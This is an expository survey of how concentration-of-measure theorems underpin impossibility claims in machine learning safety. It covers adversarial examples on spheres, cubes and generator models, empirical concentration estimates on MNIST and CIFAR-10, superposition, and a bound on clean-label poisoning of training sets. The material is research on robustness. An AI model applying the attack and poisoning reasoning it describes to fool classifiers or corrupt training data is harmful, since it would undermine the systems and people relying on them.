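# How impossibility arguments from high-dimensional geometry have fared in machine learning safety

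## What concentration of measure is and how impossibility arguments use it

A probability distribution has concentration of measure when almost all of its probability lies within a small distance of any set whose own probability is not tiny. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, trace the idea to an old geometric theorem about spheres. They credit Vitali Milman with popularizing it in the 1970s and Michel Talagrand with many of the tools that carried it to other settings. Physicists had relied on it long before the 1970s. A gas has so many molecules that its pressure hardly varies, and Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, trace the subject to the statistical mechanics of the late nineteenth century.

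Since 2018, researchers who study the safety of machine learning have also used the property, or related facts about high-dimensional space, to argue that certain failures are unavoidable. They argue that every image classifier has inputs that it will misclassify after a tiny alteration, that nobody can remove a concept from a model cleanly or change one fact without disturbing others, and that safe AI systems are too rare among possible systems for anyone to find. The theorems behind these arguments are mostly correct, but researchers dispute what they imply for real data and models.

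### Expansion and the concentration function

Concentration of measure applies to a set of points with a distance between them and a probability measure, which gives each region its share of a total probability of 1. On the surface of a globe, for example, the distance between two points is the length of the shortest route, and a region's probability is its fraction of the total area. Another example is the set of all 32×32 colour images. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels), so the set fills a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and a region's probability can be its volume.

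The expansion of a region A by ε, written A_ε, consists of A and every point within distance ε of it. Expanding Switzerland by ten kilometres adds a strip of the neighbouring countries that is fairly small compared with Switzerland itself. In high dimensions, the added strip can contain nearly all of the space.

The concentration function measures how much an expansion misses in the worst case. Pestov (2010), in *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory*, defines it as

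α(ε) = 1 − inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 },

where μ is the probability measure and "inf" picks out the smallest value. In words: go through every set that holds at least half of the probability, expand each by ε, and find the one whose expansion covers least. What that expansion leaves out is α(ε). By convention α(0) is 1/2.

A space has concentration of measure when α drops steeply as soon as ε rises above zero. An earlier paper by Pestov, *On the geometry of similarity search*, lists spheres, solid balls, cubes, binary strings and groups of rotations as examples, provided that distances on the cubes and strings are scaled so that the size of the space does not grow with its dimension. For all of them α(ε) is at most C₁·exp(−C₂ε²n), where n is the dimension and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Doubling the dimension squares the exponential factor, which makes an already small factor far smaller.

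The same property can also be stated for quantities instead of sets. If a quantity never differs between two points by more than the distance between them, it takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, lying within ε of its median except on a set of probability at most 2α(ε).

### A half-sphere in 3,072 dimensions

An isoperimetric inequality gives the least amount by which a set of a given size must grow when it expands. In the classical version, the ball has the smallest surface area of all solid bodies with the same volume. Paul Lévy proved the version that matters here, which is that among all sets that cover half of a sphere, the half-sphere grows least (Klartag, 2025, *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*). The growth calculated for the half-sphere is therefore a lower bound for every other set of that size, whatever its shape. Impossibility arguments rely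 mostly on this bound because nobody can describe the region of image space on which a neural network makes mistakes, and Lévy's inequality doesn't require a description.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the following bound. On a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space, with distance measured along the surface, the expansion of a half-sphere by ε covers at least

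1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. Take ε = 0.1. On an ordinary sphere (n = 3) the exact answer is easy to get, because the area of a band on a sphere is proportional to its height. The expanded half-sphere covers (1 + sin 0.1)/2 of the surface, about 55%. The general bound gives only 38% here, which is true but useless, since the half-sphere covered 50% to begin with. At n = 784, the number of pixels in a 28×28 greyscale image, the bound already leaves out no more than 1.2%. At n = 3,072 the exponent is about −15.4, and the expansion misses at most 1.3 parts in ten million.

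This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√n. That is 0.58 on the ordinary sphere, where n is 3, and 0.018 when n is 3,072. The edge of the half-sphere is the equator where one particular coordinate equals zero, so in high dimensions nearly every point is close to it. When n is 3,072, a step of 0.1 is more than five times the typical distance to that edge. The choice of coordinate is arbitrary, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to whichever equator is chosen.

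The argument also works for sets much smaller than half the sphere. A short lemma in Pestov's earlier paper shows that if a set A has probability greater than α(δ), its expansion by δ has probability greater than one half. Otherwise, the points farther than δ from A would have probability at least one half, and expanding them by δ would cover all but at most α(δ) of the space. That expansion doesn't touch A, so A would have probability at most α(δ), which contradicts the assumption. Once the expanded set has probability greater than one half, a second expansion covers almost all of the space.

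In 3,072 dimensions, a set that covers 1% of the sphere reaches all but 1.3 parts in ten million of it after an expansion of about 0.15. A set that covers one millionth of the sphere needs about 0.19 to reach the same coverage, so making the bad set ten thousand times smaller increases the required distance by only about a quarter. But a single point expanded by 0.1 covers less than one part in 10^3000 of the sphere, so the guarantee does depend on the set having some size.

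### Three neighbouring facts

Several other properties of high-dimensional space turn up in the same arguments, and writers sometimes cite them as if they were concentration of measure.

Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* shows that two directions drawn independently and uniformly at random in d dimensions are nearly at right angles when d is large, with a cosine of typical size 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.016, which puts the angle within about one degree of 90°. This follows from concentration of measure on the sphere, because if one direction is taken as the pole, the other almost certainly falls near the equator. The result is for directions drawn at random, so it doesn't necessarily hold for the directions a network learns in training.

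A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, a result that Gorban and Tyukin credit to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993. By Gorban and Tyukin's formula, if about 20,000 directions are chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least a 50% chance that every pair has a cosine within 0.1 of zero. With three times as many dimensions, the number of directions exceeds ten trillion. This result describes how many directions fit in a space and does not involve a bad set. Gorban and Tyukin use this kind of geometry to reach an optimistic conclusion. In a large random set of points, a simple linear rule can separate any one point from all the others, so engineers can correct a single error of an AI system without retraining it.

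Measure zero is the most elementary of the three and does not depend on high dimension. A line has no area and a surface has no volume, so a point drawn uniformly from the surrounding space has probability zero of landing on one. A set of measure zero can still be close to most points. The equator of a unit sphere has measure zero, yet in 3,072 dimensions almost the whole sphere lies within 0.1 of it. The probability of landing on a set also depends on the measure used. If all natural photographs lay on a thin surface in the image cube, that surface would have zero volume, but a randomly chosen photograph would lie on it with probability one.

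### Superposition

Some theories of how neural networks store information rely on the room for many nearly perpendicular directions in high-dimensional space. A language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, and many researchers think of features of the text (that a passage is in French, say, or concerns a court case) as directions in the space of such lists. Superposition means storing more features than the model has dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular.

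In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, since an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and the network can filter out small amounts of noise, so the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the interference. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72° apart, whereas features in thousands of dimensions can be arranged to interfere much less.

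Large language models may do the same, but the question is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds direct evidence in work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many rarely active directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. This objection has weight because researchers fix the number of directions before they train the autoencoder, so a count above the model's dimension is not in itself evidence of superposition.

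The picture of near-perpendicular features is also disputed. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related features line up with one another in meaningful ways, which suggests that models use the angles between features to encode relations. The mathematics is firmer on capacity, where *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that one layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form the next layer can read, as long as few are active at a time. But an argument about what must happen when someone edits or erases a feature depends on how trained models arrange their features, which a capacity result does not establish.

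### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

Everything so far depends on n, and for real data it is not obvious what n is. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, which is 3,072 for a small colour image. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary. It can be far lower than the ambient dimension because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. Vershynin remarks that real data often cluster around a subspace of few dimensions, and that the remaining directions contain mostly noise.

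The guarantee is weaker if the data has fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. Suppose that the data lay evenly on a 30-dimensional unit sphere inside the 3,072-dimensional space. A typical coordinate would then have size 0.18, and expanding half of the data by 0.1 would cover only about 70% of it. Pestov defines intrinsic dimension through concentration. Once distances have been scaled to a standard size, a space has intrinsic dimension d if its concentration function falls like exp(−ε²d), up to a constant in the exponent. Under that definition, researchers have to measure n rather than take it from the image format.

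### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an ox that a classifier labels a traffic light after changes to its pixels. They date the first demonstrations of adversarial examples to 2013.

Whether a change counts as slight depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Adding 0.03 to all 3,072 values of an image gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The faint overall change is therefore larger than the single-value change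 in ℓ2 distance but much smaller in ℓ∞ distance.

Concentration of measure applies to a classifier through its error region, the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the true label. If images were spread evenly over the sphere and the error region covered 1% of it, almost every image would lie within 0.15 of the error region, however the classifier was built or trained. The published theorems about classifiers refine this step, and arguments about other failures replace the error region with a different bad set.

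### The four premises

To get from such a theorem to a real system, an argument needs four premises: spread, size, distance and demand.

Spread means that the distribution is as diffuse as the theorem requires. The half-sphere calculation assumed an even distribution, and real data can easily depart from that. For example, images in which no value exceeds 0.99 fill a cube with sides only 1% shorter than the full one, but in 3,072 dimensions that smaller cube has about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume. A distribution is *localised* if almost all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. (Some papers call this "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.) A proof that compares the data with an even spread over the whole space can fail when the data are localised. Localisation alone does not make the data safe, though, because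 the smaller cube also has concentration of measure.

The size condition is that the bad set is large enough for the guarantee to apply. On the sphere, even a very small bad set is enough, as the one-millionth example showed. The condition can still fail if the bad set shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, or if there is no bad set.

The distance premise holds when the guaranteed distance is small in units that matter. In the image cube, two random points are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance. A bound from Shafahi and colleagues implies that expanding any half of the cube by 1 covers all but 0.03% of it. A distance of 1 is small compared with 22.6, and it can amount to a change of 0.018 in every value, which few viewers would notice. In ℓ∞ distance, the coverage depends heavily on which half is expanded. If an attacker can change every value by up to 0.03, the half in which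 the first value is below 0.5 grows by a slab 0.03 thick and covers 53% of the cube, regardless of the number of dimensions. The same change expands the half in which the average value is below 0.5 to cover all but a few billionths of the cube, because the average of 3,072 independent values typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.005. A theorem that holds for every set has to allow for sets like the first, so guarantees in ℓ∞ distance are much weaker on the cube than on the sphere.

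Demand means that safety requires the perfection the theorem rules out. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier can escape their theorems if it is allowed to answer "don't know", although an attacker can still push inputs into that answer. If a bank used such a classifier to read cheques, a successful attack would waste a clerk's time, whereas without the "don't know" option the bank might have paid out the wrong sum. Geometry can't settle whether the wasted time counts as a failure, because that depends on the bank.

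### What a correct theorem leaves open

Even when all four premises hold, the theorem establishes only that bad points exist nearby. An attacker still has to find one, and random search is hopeless because of the same geometry that makes bad points plentiful. A random step of length 0.1 on the 3,072-dimensional sphere is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the equator, so it moves the attacker only about 0.002 towards an equator that is typically 0.018 away. Practical attacks work because they calculate a good direction from the model. Shafahi and colleagues accept that a classifier could in principle make this calculation too hard, in which case adversarial examples would exist but do no harm.

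Arguments that safe systems are rare have a different gap, because they measure rarity by volume and training does not pick systems at random. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, and the weights that produce readable English fill a vanishing share of the space of possible weights, yet training routinely finds them. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians to study which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data, a question that comparing volumes does not answer.

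A failure that a theorem predicts may have another cause, as an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows. They enlarged MNIST's 28×28 images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2×2 blocks, the ambient dimension rises from 784 to 3,136, but the intrinsic dimension stays the same. They proved that the best achievable robustness also stays the same, once distances are scaled to the larger images. Ordinary classifiers nevertheless became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Training the classifiers on adversarial examples closed the gap, and images twice as wide then tolerated perturbations twice as large, as the proof predicts. The ordinary classifiers were therefore fragile because of how they had been trained, not because the images had more dimensions.

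## The theorems that every classifier has adversarial examples

Five papers from 2018 prove that, under certain conditions, classifiers must have adversarial examples. Each proof shows that expanding some set of inputs by a small distance makes it cover almost all inputs. The papers differ in where they assume the data lie and what they count as a successful attack, and both choices affect what the theorems imply for real classifiers.

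### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one. A one-line program could do this by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

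The researchers trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for mistakes with an attack that repeatedly moves a point in the direction that most increases the network's loss. After each step, the attack returns the point to its own sphere, so the true label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors only 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

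Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. Suppose that a model gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. Among all sets of that size, the one that lies farthest from the rest of the sphere on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. A single coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap of size μ therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since most points lie near the equator, their average distance to the cap is about the same. For any model whatever, then,

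average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and one in ten million gives 0.23. Doubling the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

A real network could do much worse than the limit, for example by scattering its errors all over the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found that all of them came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. On this dataset, then, reducing the error rate is the way to increase the distance between the data and the errors.

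A classifier can also avoid adversarial examples by making no errors at all. One of the three designs, called the quadratic network, separates the spheres with an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it got well over half of the coefficients wrong, but their effects cancelled out for almost every random point. The researchers estimated its error rate at one in a hundred billion or less, but it still had adversarial examples. They also started a network at a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

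*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples. The perfect quadratic network is a counterexample. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, in which high-dimensional geometry helps the defender. Almost any two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and almost any two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If a program links every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one large cluster and the outer points stay isolated.

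Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST's handwritten digits. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from the others, and found one by cutting along the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance to this set was 6.59. The average distance to an error was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and was reported as 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%. Since a region about the size of the ordinary network's error region could have been five times farther away, size cannot explain why that network was so fragile on digits.

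### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced spheres with a model of data closer to photographs. They assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. The numbers are independent and normally distributed, as in many image-generating networks. The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest version, this means that moving its input by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L.

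The proof takes place in the space of inputs. The normal distribution has its own isoperimetric inequality, in which the half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) grows least. If a set has probability of at least one half, expanding it by t brings its probability to at least Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now take any class that accounts for no more than half of the images. The inputs that lead to all other classes have probability of at least one half, so a modest expansion reaches most of the inputs of the chosen class. Smoothness carries this over to the pictures. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, the share that changes class under some perturbation of size η or less is at least

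1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83%. When images are scaled to match the generator's inputs, a typical image has length about √d, so a perturbation of 2L is relatively small if there are many inputs and L stays moderate.

The perturbed picture is also an output of the generator, so it is as natural as the original. The theorem covers every way of sorting pictures into classes, including the way people do it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes cannot fool people, then the theorem's assumption that natural images come from a smooth generator with very many inputs is false.

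A further result concerns transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, the same perturbation fools both on at least the fraction of images guaranteed by the main theorem, minus 2δ.

The researchers then compared the guarantee with measurements. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a generator with 100 inputs and estimated its smoothness. The theorem implied that a quarter of the images would change class under perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length. In the measurements, perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to change the class of a quarter of the images for standard networks, and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained network. The networks were about 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Part of the gap may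 come from a cautious estimate of smoothness, since the figures were much closer in the generator's input space, but the theorem still does not explain why networks fail at perturbations as small as 0.02%.

### What counts as an adversarial example

For Fawzi and colleagues, an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer, even if the new answer is correct. Gilmer and colleagues require the new answer to be wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions according to what the answer for the altered input has to differ from:

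- *Prediction change:* the classifier's answer for the original input.
- *Corrupted instance:* the true label of the original input.
- *Error region:* the true label of the altered input.

The three definitions coincide if the classifier was right to begin with and the alteration is too small to change the true label, as with faint noise on a photograph. Otherwise they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the form "answer yes if all of these boxes are ticked". Suppose the true rule requires five boxes, and a program has learned to require those five and 45 others. On a random form about half of the boxes are ticked, so both rules answer no. An attacker has to tick about 25 more boxes to change the program's answer, but can make that answer wrong by ticking only the empty boxes among the true five, usually two or three. The correct answer is then yes, and the program still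 answers no. The prediction-change definition therefore overstates this program's robustness by a factor of about ten.

A perfect classifier has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, it still has adversarial examples wherever the true label changes nearby. A theorem that uses those definitions can therefore apply to a perfect classifier, but it then proves that inputs of different classes lie close together. This closeness is a property of the task, so no improvement to the classifier could remove it.

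### Any space with concentration of measure

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) replaced the particular spaces with a general condition. Let α be the concentration function of the input space. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error, and all but a fraction α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of one. The proof uses the same two-stage expansion as Pestov's lemma.

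This version needs no isoperimetric inequality, only an upper bound on α, and mathematicians have such bounds for many spaces. The theorem therefore covers spheres, cubes, normal distributions, rotations and permutations. It also covers any input made up of independent parts, if distance is the number of parts that change. Because the theorem is so general, its constants are weaker. For strings of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate sharper figures. A classifier with an error rate of 1% reaches 50% if an attacker may flip about 1.17√n bits, and 99% at twice that number. For strings of 10,000 bits, this means 117 and 234 flips.

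In the standard examples, where α falls exponentially with dimension, the required distance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, even if the error rate is very small, unless the error rate also falls exponentially. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof works for any undesired region, not just for errors. The same reasoning can therefore extend from misclassified images to other kinds of failure.

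These theorems prove that a nearby error exists, but an attacker would still have to find it. For inputs made up of independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find it in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, as long as the error rate is not negligible. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, however, and Diochnos and colleagues state that the theorems of this period do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

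### Poisoned training data

Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied concentration to the training data. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the examples that a model learns from. Treat a whole training set of m examples as a single point, and let the distance between two training sets be the number of examples in which they differ. The bad set consists of all training sets from which the learning algorithm would produce a bad model. If a random training set is bad with probability δ, an attacker can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than

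√(m·ln(1/(δγ)))

examples. With 60,000 examples and δ and γ both at 1%, that is about 740 replacements, or 1.2% of the data. All of the replacements carry correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

This result depends much less on what the data look like. The examples can follow any distribution, because the concentration comes from their being independent of one another. Random sampling can come close to that, although pages scraped from the web are not independent. The size premise is also fairly easy to meet, since "bad" can mean that the model misclassifies one input of the attacker's choice, and a 1% chance of that over random training sets is not unusual. But the attacker has to see the complete training set in advance and know which replacements lead to a bad model, and the theorem provides no practical way to work that out.

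### The sphere theorem, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues start from the classes and how they are spread out, and do not assume that the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose that the data lie on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space. Choose a class c whose density is nowhere more than V times that of an even spread, and suppose that the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to c. At least one class always meets the second condition when there are two or more. The theorem concerns a random point of class c. With probability at least

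1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2),

either the classifier gets the point wrong, or some point within distance ε receives a different label. The proof has four steps.

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, the rest of the sphere covers at least half.
2. By Lévy's inequality, expanding the rest by ε covers at least as much as expanding a half-sphere by ε. The part that it misses therefore has a share of at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
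3. A point of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and gives the same label to everything within ε. Such a point is more than ε away from the rest of the sphere, so it lies in the part that the expansion misses.
4. Class c places at most V times as much probability on any region as an even spread would. The probability that a random point of the class is safe is therefore at most V times the share in step 2, and subtracting this from 1 gives the theorem.

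The proof doesn't require the classifier to make errors, so the theorem also applies to perfect classifiers. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it prediction change, but the difference doesn't matter here because points the classifier already gets wrong count towards the total anyway.

The strength of the guarantee then depends on V. In 3,072 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, the share in step 2 is about 1.3 parts in ten million. The theorem therefore applies to 99.99% of the class if V is 1,000, but guarantees nothing if V is ten million. A class can reach that density without being tightly packed. A cap with one ten-millionth of this sphere's area has its edge only about five degrees from the equator, so it extends almost as far as a half-sphere.

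### The cube theorem and its corrected constant

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. The shape that grows least when expanded by ε within a cube depends on its volume and on ε, so no single shape can fill the role of the half-sphere. Shafahi and colleagues instead use the inequality for normal distributions. Taking n independent, normally distributed numbers and replacing each with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1, gives a random point spread evenly over the cube. This replacement multiplies distances by at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, the height of the normal curve at its peak. Points within 2.5ε of each other before the replacement therefore end up within ε of each other in the cube. It follows that if a region fills half the cube, expanding it by ε covers at least a fraction Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube.

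The rest follows the proof for the sphere. Let U be the peak density of the class, with an even spread over the cube counting as 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, then with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random point of the class is misclassified or lies within ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different label. The theorem as printed in 2018 has exp(−2πε²) instead. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that the proof in the paper's own appendix yields only exp(−πε²).

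The corrected formula gives 99.3% for U = 1 and ε = 1, while the printed one gives 99.97%. By either formula, over 99% of the points are misclassified or within distance 1 of another class, although two random points of the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 22.6 apart.

A class has U = 1 only if it fills the entire cube evenly, so any other class must overlap with it. If ten classes shared the cube equally without overlapping, each would have U = 10, and the guarantee would be 93%. At U = 146 the guarantee disappears. If a class is evenly spread except that eight of its 3,072 colour values always stay in the lower half of their range, U is already 256. A larger ε allows a larger U, but even at ε = 2, 22 such values are enough to void the guarantee. The theorem then stops applying to the class, but this does not make the class robust.

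Fawzi and colleagues' point about human vision also applies to the cube. The theorem holds for any labelling, including the correct one. If classes of photographs had U close to 1, most photographs would lie within distance 1 of an image that really belongs to another class. But changing every value by 0.018, a distance of 1, does not turn a picture of an ox into one of a traffic light. Classes of photographs must therefore be far from evenly spread, at least at the resolution of this example.

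### Why the cube bound is weak in ℓ∞ distance

The formula for the cube is the same in ℓ∞ distance, where ε limits the change to each value, but it is much less useful. At ε = 1 an attacker could replace any image with any other, so only much smaller distances matter. For ε = 0.03, the simplified formula guarantees nothing, and the sharper form with Φ guarantees 6% if two classes each fill half of the cube.

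No better proof could raise that figure. The true class might depend only on whether the first colour value is below 0.5. A classifier that checks only this value then matches the figure exactly, because an attacker succeeds only with the 6% of images whose first value is within 0.03 of the boundary. If the limit were on ℓ2 distance instead, an attacker could put the whole allowed change into that one value.

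The ℓ∞ guarantee improves when there are many small classes, as in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If each class evenly filled a thousandth of the cube, the guarantee would be about 22% at ε = 0.03. Shafahi and colleagues obtain much stronger results for attacks that change a few values by any amount. With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough to produce adversarial examples for 99% of the points.

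### Enlarged digits and the role of the data

The cube theorem implies that larger images are easier to attack only if U stays the same as the dimension n grows. In that case, the necessary ε in ℓ2 distance stays the same while the cube's diameter grows as √n, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the cube. But U can change, as Shafahi and colleagues show with enlarged MNIST digits. When the digits are enlarged b times in each direction, fooling the best possible classifier takes a perturbation exactly b times as large, so its size relative to the image stays the same.

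The proof converts a classifier for either digit size into one for the other. Enlarging small digits lets a classifier for large digits handle them, and it multiplies any perturbation by b. Averaging each block of a large digit lets a classifier for small digits handle it, and it divides the perturbation by at least b. Neither size can therefore be fundamentally easier to defend. In the cube theorem, U rises with b just fast enough to cancel the shrinking exponential.

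A further comparison used two datasets with almost the same number of dimensions. Digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring pixels being less alike in photographs than in digits, which should make the photographs more spread out and give them a smaller U. They conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension itself, is the main cause of vulnerability.

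The proof about enlarged digits is solid, but the comparison with photographs is weaker support for the conclusion, because recognising animals and vehicles is also harder than reading digits and the researchers did not measure U for either dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-digit findings inconclusive because the setting is so simple. Copying pixels adds dimensions without adding detail, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains new information. Shafahi and colleagues ask in their title whether adversarial examples are inevitable, but they call the question ill-posed because the limit on robustness depends on the dataset, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

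## Whether real images are spread out as the theorems require

The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out similarly. Since 2019, researchers have checked this on real datasets, at first by searching for regions that grow slowly when expanded. Later work measured the distances between classes and the volume each class fills.

### Estimating concentration from samples

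If every region that holds 5% of the images covered at least half of them after expansion by ε, an attacker could make any classifier with a 5% error rate misclassify at least half of the images by changing each by at most ε. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the smallest share of images that such a region covers after expansion, for MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's photographs.

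Nobody knows the distribution behind either dataset or can check every possible region, so the researchers worked from samples and searched only among simple shapes. For ℓ∞ distance, a candidate region was everything outside a small number of boxes, and for ℓ2 distance it was a union of balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true minimum as the numbers of shapes and samples grow together. They also tried more flexible shapes, such as regions defined by a neural network, but the results did not hold for images that weren't used in the search.

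A program places the boxes by picking out images with many close neighbours, grouping them into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. The bad region is everything outside the boxes. Expanding it by ε trims the edges of the boxes, which adds few images to the region if most images in the boxes lie well inside them. The researchers then counted how many images not used in the search fell in the region and in its expansion.

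Any region found this way gives an upper bound on the minimum, so a better search can only lower the estimate, apart from sampling error. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, the search found a region that contained 5.9% of the images before expansion and 18.1% after.

For comparison, the researchers used one of the most robust networks of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. It misclassified 12.7% of ordinary photographs and 53.0% of photographs under attack. A region holding 14.2% of the images covered only 29.2% of them after expansion, so concentration of measure accounts for at most 29 of those 53 percentage points. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the network failed on 10.7% of the digits under attack, which was much closer to the estimated minimum of 8.3%.

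The ℓ2 results test the spread premise more directly, since the cube theorem is strong in that distance. A region containing 5.1% of CIFAR-10's images contained only 6.6% when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.98. If the images filled the cube evenly, any region that started with 5.1% would have contained at least 79% after the same expansion.

The search finds a region rather than a classifier. A classifier that erred only in that region would be as robust as the estimate implies, but Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that there may be no learning algorithm that can produce it.

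### Tighter estimates from half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, so a program can calculate exactly which images the expansion covers.

Their choice rests on an extension of the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions. The original version assumes that the data vary equally in all directions. In the extended version for ℓ2 distance, a set of probability a that expands by ε covers at least

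Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/s),

where s is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. The more the data stretch in some direction, the less a given ε achieves. This matters for photographs because their pixel values rise and fall together. In an evenly filled cube, shifting every value by 0.03 moves the average by about six standard deviations. The average brightness of real photographs varies far more, and the same shift is small by comparison.

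The search is for a direction in which the images vary a lot relative to how much an attacker can change them. It starts from the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the dataset, and tests modified versions of each.

Prescott and colleagues first tested the method on 784-dimensional normal data, where any region with half the probability is known to grow to at least 84.13% when every value can change by one standard deviation. The half-space method found a region that grew to 84.18%, while every region the box method found grew to 100%. The earlier estimates had therefore been far too high, at least on data of this kind.

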